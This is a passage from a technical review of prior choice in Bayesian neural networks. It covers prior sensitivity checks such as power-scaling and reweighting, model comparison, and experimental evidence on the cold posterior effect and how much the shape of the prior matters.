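These checks are harder with many inputs, because nobody can plot the whole of a function of 100 variables. A designer can plot the output along a line between two real cases, or count how many images each simulated network puts in each class, but these methods show only a small part of the function. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) instead averages a network's predictions over the prior before training, then measures how often the regions that the averaged predictions mark as likely contain the true value. It does this for Gaussian weight priors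 of several widths and for a prior tuned to match a Gaussian process. *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (2025) acknowledges that no general check, visual or numerical, reveals every aspect of a model's predictions.

### Revising the prior after seeing the data

*Bayesian Workflow* recommends prior predictive checks partly because they rely on simulations, which lets the designer refine a model without using the data several times. This holds only if the designer judges what is plausible from something other than the data. A designer who has already plotted the observations and keeps adjusting the prior until the simulated curves resemble them is fitting the model by hand, and so uses the data twice, once to choose the prior and again to update it.

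Writing down the thresholds and test functions before opening the data file is an easy precaution, and setting aside some of the data for a final test is a stronger one. Gelman and colleagues accept that observations sometimes force a change, for instance by revealing an interaction between two inputs that the original model left out. They argue that a designer who chooses an informative prior at that stage has to justify it without reference to the data.

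## How is sensitivity to the prior measured after fitting?

Prior sensitivity is how much a conclusion changes when the designer replaces the prior with another reasonable one. The most direct way to measure it is to refit the model under each alternative and compare the results. This can take days per prior for a large network, so researchers have developed faster methods that reuse an existing fit. These work well for models with a few parameters but tend to fail for models with thousands of weights. Even refitting under every alternative can miss a function that all the compared priors exclude.

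### Refitting under other priors

Sensitivity depends on the question as well as the model. In its 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian methods, the US Food and Drug Administration asks companies to show that a trial's conclusions hold under other priors but doesn't prescribe a method, according to Penn. Statisticians often repeat the analysis with an enthusiastic prior and a sceptical one.

In Penn's made-up cancer trial, 18 of 40 patients responded. If the enthusiast's prior for the response rate is centred on 45% and the sceptic's on 20%, both with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, their posterior means are 45% and 36%. Both are more than 99% sure that the true rate is above 20%, so that conclusion is robust. But the enthusiast is 99.7% sure that it is above 30%, while the sceptic is only 83% sure.

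With a neural network, the designer should compare predictions, since individual weights have no fixed meaning. Herbert Lee, in *Priors for Neural Networks*, fitted one data set with five different priors. The task was to predict the concentration of ozone at ground level from the day of the year. Lee used this single input so that the average curve under each posterior could go on one plot:

| Prior | How it treats the weights | Average fitted curve |
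|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Gaussian of fixed width on the input weights | Very smooth |
| Müller and Rios Insua | Three-level hierarchy with default settings | Smooth |
| Neal | Hierarchy with a scale for each unit | More features |
| Restricted flat | Flat within wide bounds | More features |
| Independence Jeffreys | Calculated from the likelihood by a formal rule | More features |

The choice of prior clearly changed how closely the curve followed the data, but the prior's form seems to have mattered less than its settings. Lee set the weight-decay prior to shrink the weights a lot and Neal's prior to shrink them very little, and pointed out that either could have done the opposite. With the strongest shrinkage, weight decay gives a horizontal line at the average ozone level, and with the weakest it gives the same fit as the flat prior. The exact bounds on the flat prior made little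 difference, because the functions outside them were numerically indistinguishable from functions inside. Lee compared only the average curves, so the study doesn't show how the uncertainty around them changed.

Changing one setting at a time can also be misleading. In *The Sensitivity of Variational Bayesian Neural Network Performance to Hyperparameters*, Koermer and Klein (2025) refitted small networks under 750 combinations of settings for each of two artificial data sets and two versions of variational inference. The standard deviation of the weight prior ranged from about 0.3 to 3. They calculated how much of the variation in the networks' performance each setting explained. The prior's standard deviation explained at most 5% on its own, but it explained 30% to 67% when they included its interactions with other settings, such as the number of hidden units.

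The width scaling rule predicts an interaction of this kind, and averaging over widths hides it. The learning rate, which is not part of the prior, explained even more, 69% to 94% with interactions included. A designer who refits under a new prior without retuning the training may therefore mistake an effect of the learning rate for an effect of the prior.

### Power-scaling

Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, describe a way to test a prior without refitting, which they provide in the R package priorsense. They raise the prior density to a power α, so that the posterior becomes proportional to

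P(w)^α × P(D | w)

Raising the prior to a power α strengthens it if α is above one and weakens it if α is below one. For example, a Gaussian with standard deviation σ becomes a Gaussian with standard deviation σ/√α.

The method then uses importance sampling, which gives each existing posterior draw a weight so that the weighted draws represent the new posterior. The weight is the ratio of the new posterior density to the old one. The likelihood cancels, leaving

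weight = P(w)^(α − 1)

The program only has to evaluate the prior at each draw, which is very cheap.

In the earlier example of a standard Gaussian prior and one observation at 10, raising the prior to the power α gives a posterior mean of 10/(1 + α). Powers of 0.5, 1 and 2 give means of 6.7, 5 and 3.3. Each doubling lowers the mean by about 1.7, or more than two posterior standard deviations, so the result depends heavily on the prior.

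Reweighting draws from a power of 1 to a power of 2 is unreliable, even in this example. At a power of 2, a draw at 4 gets about 22,000 times the weight of a draw at 6, so a few low draws would determine the result. At 1.1 the ratio is only 2.7. Kallioinen and colleagues therefore use powers very close to 1 and estimate how fast the posterior changes there. They measure the change with a distance between cumulative distributions, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and treat a rate of 0.05 per doubling of the power as a sign of sensitivity. For a standard Gaussian posterior, this corresponds to the mean shifting by about 0.3 standard deviations.

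### Telling a conflict from weak data

A posterior can be sensitive to the prior because the prior contradicts the data, or because the data contain little information. To tell these apart, Kallioinen and colleagues also raise the likelihood to a power, which is like changing the number of observations. The table gives the posterior mean and standard deviation for three versions of the Gaussian example:

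| Case | Prior power 0.5 | Prior power 2 | Likelihood power 0.5 | Likelihood power 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict: prior SD 1, observation 10, noise 1 | 6.7 ± 0.8 | 3.3 ± 0.6 | 3.3 ± 0.8 | 6.7 ± 0.6 |
| Weak data: prior SD 1, observation 1, noise 10 | 0.0 ± 1.4 | 0.0 ± 0.7 | 0.0 ± 1.0 | 0.0 ± 1.0 |
| Strong data: prior SD 10, observation 10, noise 1 | 10.0 ± 1.0 | 9.8 ± 1.0 | 9.8 ± 1.4 | 10.0 ± 0.7 |

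When the prior and the data conflict, strengthening the prior and strengthening the likelihood move the posterior mean in opposite directions. Only the prior has much effect when the data are weak, and only the likelihood does when they are strong.

Kallioinen and colleagues found a conflict between the prior and the data in a model that predicts body fat from 13 measurements, such as age, weight and wrist circumference. They gave every coefficient a standard Gaussian prior, and both the preliminary prior predictive checks and the posterior estimates looked reasonable. Power-scaling flagged the wrist coefficient, with a sensitivity of 0.12 to the prior and 0.09 to the likelihood. Wrists vary in size much less than abdomens do, so a wrist coefficient has to be larger to have the same effect on the prediction, and the prior was pulling it toward zero. After they adjusted each prior to the spread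 of its measurement, the estimate moved from −1.45 to −1.86.

The data provide little information about the coefficients in a model that distinguishes 100 genuine Swiss banknotes from 100 counterfeits. The six measurements separate the two groups perfectly, so the likelihood levels off as the coefficients grow, as it did in the forensic glass example. All six coefficients were sensitive to the prior, and no choice of prior would remove this sensitivity. Most of the coefficients responded little to the likelihood.

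Kallioinen and colleagues caution against adjusting a prior repeatedly until the warnings disappear. If a prior expresses real knowledge, its conflict with the data may be worth reporting and may not be a reason to change the prior.

### Why reweighting fails for a whole network

Suppose that a network has 10,000 weights with standard Gaussian priors, and that under the posterior they are still distributed much as they were under the prior. The logarithm of a draw's importance weight is

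(α − 1) log P(w) = −(α − 1) ‖w‖²/2 + constant

The squared length ‖w‖² has a standard deviation of about 141. With a power of 1.1, the log importance weights therefore have a standard deviation of 0.05 × 141, or about 7. A draw whose log weight is one standard deviation above the mean gets about 1,200 times the weight of a draw at the mean. Out of 1,000 draws, the one with the largest weight would typically have more than half of the total.

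Raising the prior to a power of 1.1 reduces the typical length of the weight vector from 100 to about 95, and almost no draw from the original distribution is that short. So the existing draws contain practically no information about the posterior under the new prior, even though the prior on each weight seems to change very little.

A smaller step, such as a power of 1.01, keeps the importance weights fairly even, but the posterior then shifts too little to distinguish the shift from random error. With 4,000 independent draws, the error in the estimated shift is about 0.8 posterior standard deviations per doubling, well above the 0.3 that the threshold is meant to detect.

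In practice, the designer can either scale only the priors on the hyperparameters or refit the network. Scaling only those priors keeps the importance weights manageable, since they depend on a few hyperparameters instead of thousands of network weights. Kallioinen and colleagues recommend scaling only the top level of any hierarchical prior for a different reason. If σ controls the network weights and the designer scales both P(σ) and P(w | σ), the change affects the network weights twice, perhaps in opposite directions.

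The designer should still look at the predictions. In a Gaussian process model of head acceleration during a simulated motorcycle crash, Kallioinen and colleagues found that the predictions about 20 milliseconds after impact were sensitive to the priors on the hyperparameters. Doubling the width of the prior on the curve's amplitude removed this sensitivity. The hyperparameters themselves remained sensitive, but this mattered little because the data cannot determine them separately.

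Scaling a hyperparameter's prior leaves other assumptions untested, such as the Gaussian shape of the weight distribution. It can also miss the effects of larger changes. In a hierarchical model of a treatment for ear infections, power-scaling detected a badly chosen prior on one hyperparameter but found no sensitivity in the treatment effects. Refitting the model with more sensible priors changed the estimates of those effects as well.

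Refits of a large network also have a weakness, because they rely on approximate inference. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) warn that the prior's influence may depend substantially on which approximation the designer uses.

### Model comparison is more sensitive than prediction

A change to the prior that hardly affects a model's predictions can still change which of two models has the higher marginal likelihood. Suppose the designer has one observation at 1 with unit noise, and widens a zero-mean Gaussian prior's standard deviation from 10 to 100. The posterior mean moves only from 0.99 to 1.00, but the marginal likelihood falls about tenfold, from 0.0395 to 0.0040.

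The drop follows from an identity. If P₀ and P₁ are two priors for the same model, then

P₁(D) / P₀(D) = average of P₁(w)/P₀(w) over the posterior under P₀

Near the observation, both priors are almost flat, and the wider one has a tenth of the density. This difference cancels when the posterior is normalized, but it still lowers the marginal likelihood. If ten well-determined parameters each had a prior ten times wider, the marginal likelihood would fall by a factor of about ten billion.

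Widening the prior can reverse the result of a model comparison. If the observation is changed to 3, we can compare the model with one in which the unknown is exactly zero. With a prior standard deviation of 10, the data favour a non-zero value by 8.6 to 1. With a standard deviation of 100, they favour zero by 1.1 to 1, although the estimate is about 3 in both cases. Statisticians call this the Lindley–Bartlett paradox. It is a concern for anyone who uses the marginal likelihood to choose a network's size or structure, as MacKay did.

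Hu and McEwen (2026), in *Efficient prior sensitivity analysis for Bayesian model comparison*, offer a cheaper way to check this kind of sensitivity. They start with draws from the posterior under one prior, weight each by P₁(w)/P₀(w), and resample them in proportion to these weights. They then estimate the marginal likelihood from the resampled draws, using the fact that

1/P(D) = average of φ(w) / [P(D | w) P(w)] over the posterior

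φ can be any distribution that integrates to one and lies within the region the posterior covers. If φ has thicker tails than the posterior, a few draws can dominate the average, so Hu and McEwen train a neural network to produce a φ that resembles the posterior, then narrow φ slightly.

Two checks show whether the result is usable. The first is the Pareto k̂ diagnostic, which measures how heavy the upper tail of the importance weights is. If k̂ is above 0.7, the designer has to refit the model. The second is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted draws that would be about as informative. If it falls below 95% of the actual number of draws, retraining φ is enough. In a test with ten parameters, the estimate was badly wrong when the new prior was narrower than the likelihood, and the first check detected the problem.

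Hu and McEwen also tried the method on a cosmological model in which one parameter measures the strength of primordial gravitational waves. Changing the prior from uniform on the parameter's logarithm to uniform on the parameter itself cut the marginal likelihood by a factor of about 17. Their method reproduced this within its margin of error. It took less than an hour on one processor core for each alternative prior, whereas a full refit took over 1,000 core-hours, about 3,000 to 6,000 times as much computation.

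The new posterior has to lie where the original draws are, so it makes sense to start from the widest prior and move to narrower ones. The weights are again ratios of prior densities, and with thousands of parameters they would probably fail as they do in power-scaling.

### Training one network to answer under many priors

Another approach does the slow computation in advance. *BayesFlow 2* describes software that trains a neural network on simulated data to infer the parameters of a scientific model. The designer can make the prior's settings, such as its width, an extra input to this network. During training, each simulation uses a different setting. Afterwards, the user supplies the real data and any setting from the range used in training, and gets an approximate posterior almost immediately.

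Elsemüller, Olischläger and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity-Aware Amortized Bayesian Inference*, tested the idea on a model of the early spread of COVID-19, with priors raised to powers between 0.5 and 2. With about 16,000 simulations, they estimated that training a separate network for each of 1,000 priors would take about 93 hours. One network that covered all the priors took 26 minutes, and its average error was about 2% higher. The prior strongly affected the estimated noise in case reports but barely changed the predicted number of cases.

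In a study of human decision-making, Elsemüller and colleagues combined 81 versions of a prior, 100 resampled data sets and 20 separately trained networks, which gave 162,000 results. The results differed most between networks. All 20 networks were nearly perfect on simulated data but disagreed widely on the real data, which suggests that the simulations left something out. *BayesFlow 2* warns that a network may then deviate from the true posterior. A designer who trained only one network might have mistaken its errors for robust conclusions.

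The designer has to choose the range of priors before training. These experiments also used scientific models with far fewer unknowns than a large network has weights, so they don't show that the method would work for a prior on weights.

### Reporting a range over a set of priors

Robust Bayesian analysis starts from a whole set of priors and reports the range of conclusions they lead to. The set usually includes every weighted average of a few chosen priors. If prior k has weight λₖ in such an average and gives the data marginal likelihood Zₖ, the posterior is

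P(w | D) = Σₖ λₖ Zₖ Pₖ(w | D) / Σₖ λₖ Zₖ

The posterior under a mixture of the chosen priors is a weighted average of their individual posteriors, so its average prediction lies between the lowest and highest average predictions those priors give. The designer only has to fit the model once for each prior to find this range.

*Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) applies this to neural networks, with a set of likelihoods as well as a set of priors. The method trains a Bayesian neural network for every combination of prior and likelihood, so five priors and three likelihoods would need 15 networks, according to *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024). The review also reports that the method was more robust than a standard Bayesian neural network when new data differed from the training data.

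The robust range can be very cautious. For the observation at 10 with unit noise, Gaussian priors with standard deviations of 1 and 4 give posterior means of 5 and 9.4, so the robust range runs from 5 to 9.4. A designer who gave each prior a probability of one half and applied Bayes' rule would get 9.4, because the observation is more than a billion times as likely under the wider prior. The robust range does not use this evidence. It may still be the better choice if the designer has no confidence in any particular weighting, but a very broad set of priors can make the range too wide to be useful.

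### When every prior excludes the truth

Low sensitivity among similar priors does not show that any of them allows the truth. In the earlier example, a stranger picks one of three coins, two fair and one with heads on both sides. Suppose two observers are certain that the coin is fair but disagree about which fair coin it is. After 30 heads in a row, both still predict heads with 50% probability, and so does every weighted average of their priors. The prediction is therefore perfectly robust by any of these measures. An observer who had given the two-headed coin a probability of one in a million would by now favour it by about 1,000 to 1.

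Power-scaling cannot reveal that a prior has ruled out a hypothesis, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. A uniform prior on a bounded interval, such as Neal's prior on the distance of the separating line, doesn't change under power-scaling, so its measured sensitivity is exactly zero whatever it excludes. Reweighting has a similar limit in practice when a prior nearly excludes a function, because it can only use existing draws.

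The comparison should therefore include at least one prior that differs in which functions it makes possible, such as one with heavier tails or a larger network. The designer can use the awkward functions they listed before fitting to help choose this prior. If the model cannot represent the truth, refitting under other priors won't reveal the error, so the designer has to compare the predictions with observations.

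## How much does the choice of prior change results in real networks?

Many Bayesian neural networks predict held-out data better when the designer makes the posterior narrower than Bayes' rule prescribes. This is called the cold posterior effect, and it prompted several large experiments on how much the prior matters. In most of them, changing the shape of the prior distribution on the weights made little difference to accuracy, with fully connected networks the clearest exception.

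### Cold posteriors

A cold posterior raises the likelihood and the prior to the same power:

P_T(w | D) ∝ [P(D | w) × P(w)]^(1/T)

The temperature T is 1 for the ordinary posterior and below 1 for a cold one. At T = 0.1, every observation counts ten times and a Gaussian prior narrows to about a third of its width. Because cooling strengthens the prior and the likelihood equally, the most probable weights stay the same and the distribution contracts around them. With a standard Gaussian prior and one observation at 10, the posterior mean is 5 at every temperature, but the standard deviation falls from 0.71 at T = 1 to 0.22 at T = 0.1. As T approaches zero, only the most probable weights remain, as in ordinary training with weight decay.

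If the prior and likelihood correctly describe how the data arise, no other prediction has a better expected log score than the Bayesian average at T = 1. So if cooling reliably helps, something must be wrong with the prior, the likelihood or the approximate inference.

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) drew attention to the problem in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* by sampling the posteriors of two networks. One was a residual network (a deep convolutional network with shortcuts between layers) that classified CIFAR10 photographs, and the other judged whether film reviews were positive. The photograph classifier improved markedly at temperatures below 1/10, and even at 1/10,000 it beat both the ordinary posterior and a network trained in the usual way. The review classifier did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. Several earlier papers had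 also used cold posteriors, one of them because of a programming mistake. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian network that performed well at T = 1.

They came to suspect the prior partly because the sampler and the likelihood seemed sound. To check the sampler, they generated data from tiny networks with weights drawn from the prior, so that T = 1 had to be best on average. Their sampler agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and both did best at T = 1. The likelihood was the same one that works well in ordinary training.

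Researchers drew residual networks from a prior with a standard Gaussian on every weight. Each network gave most of its probability to the same few classes for almost every photograph, although the probabilities averaged over 100 networks were nearly equal across classes. Tran and colleagues found the same problem in a smaller image classifier.

The cold posterior effect remained at every prior width tested. A calculation for a simpler network suggests why rescaling the weights might not be enough. In a very wide, fully connected ReLU network without offsets, the outputs for two inputs at right angles have a correlation of 0.32 after one hidden layer and 0.87 after ten, whatever the scale of the weights. A deep random network therefore produces very similar outputs for very different images, and tends to predict the same class for all of them. A residual network differs in its details but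 may well have a similar tendency.

### Priors modelled on trained weights

In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Vincent Fortuin and colleagues looked for better priors by examining the weights of networks trained in the ordinary way, but without weight decay, so that no prior would influence the weights. In a fully connected network trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian, roughly like those of a Laplace distribution. In convolutional networks, neighbouring weights within a filter were strongly correlated.

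They built these patterns into priors. For heavy tails, they used the Laplace and the Student-t, a bell-shaped distribution whose tails follow a power law. For convolutional networks, they also tried a Gaussian whose correlations weaken as the distance between pixels grows. They sampled each posterior with five Markov chains, each making 2,700 passes through the data. Besides the digits and CIFAR10, they used FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images.

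| Network | Better prior | Change in predictions | Cold posterior effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits and clothing | Heavy-tailed | Considerably better at T = 1 | Disappeared or reversed |
| Small convolutional, digits and clothing | Correlated Gaussian | Slightly better | Largely unchanged |
| Residual, CIFAR10 | Correlated Gaussian | Better, mainly at low temperatures | Slightly stronger |

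The results for the fully connected network support the suspicion that a poor prior can cause the effect. The effect in the residual network is harder to explain this way, since a better prior made it stronger. Trained weights were an unreliable guide to choosing a prior. The small convolutional network had heavy-tailed weights after training too, but heavy-tailed priors did worse than Gaussian ones in almost every test of it.

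The same researchers tried three priors on nine regression data sets. The Student-t had the lowest median squared error on four, the Gaussian on three and the Laplace on two. On a robot arm data set, the Student-t's error was 0.96 and the Gaussian's was 1.52, but on a ship data set, the Student-t's was 1.68 and the Gaussian's was 1.15. These rankings mean little because the Markov chains had not converged: a diagnostic that should be very close to 1 was between 1.5 and 2.5. None of the nine data sets showed a cold posterior effect.

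### Near-exact sampling

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), the project Hoffman described in the forum thread, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues tried to remove doubts about inference by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 specialised processors. Each sample for the photograph classifier took about an hour, and the whole run took as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training. At T = 1, the resulting network classified 89.6% of the CIFAR10 test images correctly, compared with 83.4% for a conventionally trained network. On film reviews, they tried temperatures from 0.03 to 10, and T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood.

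They also compared three priors on the reviews. The logistic distribution has somewhat heavier tails than the Gaussian, and the mixture combines a wider and a narrower Gaussian:

| Prior | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 86.6% | 0.029 | −0.311 |
| Mixture of two Gaussians | 86.3% | 0.025 | −0.317 |
| Logistic | 86.9% | 0.024 | −0.304 |

With 25,000 test reviews, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, so these differences are close to the noise. The alternative priors also differed only mildly from a Gaussian. The logistic distribution has a kurtosis of 4.2, compared with 3 for a Gaussian, and its tails are far lighter than a Cauchy's. We therefore can't infer from this comparison how a very different prior would change the results.

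The width of the Gaussian prior mattered little as long as the prior wasn't too narrow. As in the forensic glass example, a wide prior favours networks that are nearly certain of every answer, but Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the average over such networks can still be moderate. If seven of ten sampled networks are certain that a photograph shows a cat and the other three are certain that it shows a dog, the average gives the cat a probability of 70%. For some test photographs, some of the networks they sampled were nearly certain that the true label was right, and others were nearly certain that it was wrong.

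### Augmented images and curated labels

Izmailov and colleagues attributed the cold posterior effect mainly to data augmentation, in which training uses randomly flipped and shifted copies of each image. When they ran Wenzel and colleagues' code without augmentation, the effect disappeared. Fortuin and colleagues found that it also almost disappeared in their residual networks without augmentation. A plausible reason is that the copies provide extra evidence, but the likelihood still counts each image only once. If the copies of an image provide as much evidence as five independent images, a temperature of 1/5 gives the likelihood about the right weight.

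Augmentation can't fully explain the effect. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Seth Nabarro and colleagues in which the effect persisted even with a principled Bayesian treatment of augmentation. Wenzel and colleagues also found the effect on film reviews without using augmentation, but Izmailov and colleagues found no effect there. The two groups used different samplers and very different priors, with standard deviations of 1 and about 0.15 respectively, and either difference might explain the disagreement.

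Laurence Aitchison proposed that curated labels cause the effect. Suppose a photograph enters a data set only if three people independently give it the same label. If each chooses that label with probability p, all three do so with probability p³, so the label should count roughly three times as much as usual in the log-likelihood. Cooling supplies some of that extra weight. According to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), curation can explain only part of the effect. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) treats the three as separate possible causes.

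If augmentation or curation is the cause, the likelihood is at fault, and an improvement from cooling is poor evidence against the prior.

### Four priors and seven approximations

Very few people can afford 60 million passes through their data. Cheng and colleagues therefore compared priors under the cheaper methods that practitioners actually use. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST and a larger residual network on CIFAR10, without augmentation. They tried four families of prior, the Gaussian, Laplace, Student-t and Cauchy, with seven methods of approximate inference:

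- Two versions of mean-field variational inference, which gives each weight its own independent Gaussian.
- A Laplace approximation, which trains one network normally and then fits a Gaussian around the solution. (It shares only a name with the Laplace prior.)
- Two particle methods, which train several networks together, drawing them towards probable weights while pushing them apart.
- Function-space versions of both particle methods, which push apart the networks' outputs instead of their weights.

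They varied the temperature from 1 down to 10⁻⁷ and repeated each setting with three random seeds. They tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for every combination of data set, method, prior and temperature. Only the Laplace approximation could not be run with every prior, because their software did not support all the calculations.

The prior family had little or no effect on accuracy. For a given method and data set, the curves for the different priors largely overlapped at all temperatures, even though a Cauchy has far heavier tails than a Gaussian. The results were similar for three measures of the quality of the predicted probabilities. The priors differed most clearly with one particle method on FashionMNIST, but this difference was still much smaller than the differences between methods.

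The choice of inference method mattered much more. Mean-field variational inference showed a strong cold posterior effect, and even at its best temperatures it was usually the least accurate. The Laplace approximation predicted only slightly better, and its results depended heavily on the measure used. The particle methods often matched or beat ordinary training. Their results changed little with temperature when they pushed the networks' weights apart, and somewhat more when they pushed the outputs apart. Cheng and colleagues advise practitioners to choose the inference method first, then tune the temperature, and only then work on the family of the prior.

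They also warn against concluding that priors are unimportant. They fixed the width of each prior in advance, so they tested only the effect of its shape. Their tuning budget was small, and they selected settings by accuracy, which may not give the best uncertainty estimates. They did not test structured priors such as the correlated Gaussian, priors learned from related data sets, or priors on functions, such as those Tran and colleagues used to gain up to 1.9 percentage points.

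The wide range of temperatures is also less informative about priors than it looks. At a temperature of 10⁻⁷, each image counts ten million times in the formula, and the posterior shrinks almost to its most probable points. The prior then acts only as a penalty on the weights, so at the lowest temperatures the experiment effectively compares four kinds of weight decay.

### How an approximation can cause the effect

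Even with a perfect prior and likelihood, mean-field variational inference can produce a cold posterior effect. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves this for linear regression, where both the exact posterior and the approximation can be calculated.

Suppose that a model has two inputs and predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both weights have standard Gaussian priors, and the noise has standard deviation 1. The training data are ten observations, all at x₁ = x₂ = 1. They determine the sum of the weights well but reveal nothing about the difference. The exact posterior represents this with a strong negative correlation between w₁ and w₂, but the mean-field approximation has to treat them as independent. It finds the right means but distorts the uncertainty:

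| New input | Exact standard deviation | Mean-field standard deviation | Temperature that corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), like the training data | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| (1, −1), unlike the training data | 1.41 | 0.43 | 11 |

The approximation's predictive variance is too high on familiar inputs and far too low on unfamiliar ones. Cooling multiplies its variance by T, which helps on familiar inputs but worsens the error on unfamiliar ones. Odgers and colleagues prove that, when the weights have equal prior variances, the approximation's average predictive variance over the training inputs is at least as high as the exact posterior's.

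The problem can become extreme with many weights. For example, with 1,000 weights and ten observations at the same input, scaled so that the prediction has a prior variance of 1, the exact posterior reduces that variance to 0.09. The approximation reduces it only to 0.99.

Test images in standard benchmarks resemble the training images, so they correspond to the first row of the table. If neural networks behave like the linear model, this could explain why variational methods showed such a strong cold posterior effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. However, the proof applies to a linear model, so it doesn't establish that networks behave the same way.

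In Koermer and Klein's sensitivity study of small variational networks, the width of the prior mattered mainly through its interactions with other settings, as described earlier, and the best width depended on the data set. With standard variational inference, a standard deviation near 1 was best on average for one data set, and the smallest value tested, about 0.3, was best for the other.

Koermer and Klein also varied the weight of the term that keeps the approximate posterior close to the prior. Bayes' rule corresponds to a weight of 1, but on average the networks did best at 0.1, the lowest value tested. A weight of 0.1 has a similar effect to cooling but strengthens only the likelihood, as if each observation counted ten times. They suspect it helps because the prior is almost certainly wrong. Odgers and colleagues' result suggests another possibility, that it partly corrects the approximation.

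### Do priors matter little, or does crude inference hide their effect?

Both explanations have some support. Fortuin and colleagues repeated their CIFAR10 experiment with mean-field variational inference and found that all the priors performed similarly, and far worse than with sampling on nearly every measure. They suggest that the prior can't have much effect on an approximation this restricted. If so, we can learn little about the exact posteriors from Cheng and colleagues' results for variational methods.

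But crude inference can't explain why Izmailov and colleagues also found small differences between priors with near-exact sampling. Nor can it explain why the priors gave similar results at T = 1 in the convolutional networks that Fortuin and colleagues sampled. Those results differed mainly at lower temperatures.

The architecture may account for much of the pattern. Cheng and colleagues studied only convolutional networks, and the shape of the weight distribution may add little to the strong assumptions already built into convolution. Heavy-tailed priors clearly helped at T = 1 in fully connected networks, which lack that structure, so the two studies may not conflict. Running Cheng and colleagues' seven methods on fully connected networks would help test this. If the priors still made no difference there, crude inference would be the likelier explanation.

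Someone classifying tens of thousands of ordinary images with a convolutional network can probably start with a Gaussian prior of sensible width and focus on inference. The width still needs care, since Izmailov and colleagues found that a prior that was too narrow hurt performance.

### Small data sets and unfamiliar inputs

The image benchmarks are a poor test of how much a prior matters when data is scarce, which is when it should matter most. MNIST and FashionMNIST each have 60,000 training images and CIFAR10 has 50,000, whereas a medical study may have a few hundred patients, so its results depend much more on the prior.

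Wenzel and colleagues reduced the size of their training sets and got opposite results on their two problems. With fewer photographs, the Bayesian network's predicted probabilities worsened much less than those from ordinary training with the same prior, but with fewer film reviews they worsened faster. Neal's early tests on small data sets were encouraging, but they did not isolate the prior's effect either.

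Unfamiliar inputs are a separate problem, because a network can do well on test images and badly on slightly different ones. Izmailov and colleagues tested several methods on CIFAR10 images that had been blurred, covered in noise or otherwise corrupted:

| Method | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 71.0% |
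| Fifty ordinary networks, averaged | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| A cheaper sampler | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |

The method closest to the exact posterior was the most accurate on normal images and the least accurate on corrupted ones. The prior is a plausible cause of the poor result on corrupted images. Suppose that 100 pixels are black in every training image. The data then don't constrain the weights on those pixels, so each sampled network keeps random weights from the prior, whereas weight decay would shrink them to zero. If the weights have a standard deviation of 1 and noise changes each of these pixels by 0.5, the total reaching a hidden unit changes by about 5, enough to overwhelm the real signal. At a temperature of 0.01, the weights have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the change is only about 0.5. Izmailov and colleagues found that lowering the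 temperature made their networks much more robust to noise.

Cooling would have the opposite effect in Odgers and colleagues' example, where the approximation is already too confident about unfamiliar inputs. A temperature tuned on familiar images may therefore be too high or too low for unfamiliar ones, depending on the inference method.

Few of these experiments compared priors on unfamiliar inputs. Fortuin and colleagues tested the calibration of their fully connected networks on rotated images, and the networks' ability to detect images from a different data set. Heavy-tailed priors, which had lowered the error on ordinary test images, gave no consistent advantage on these unfamiliar ones. On digits, they made calibration worse and left detection about the same. On clothing, they improved calibration but made detection worse.
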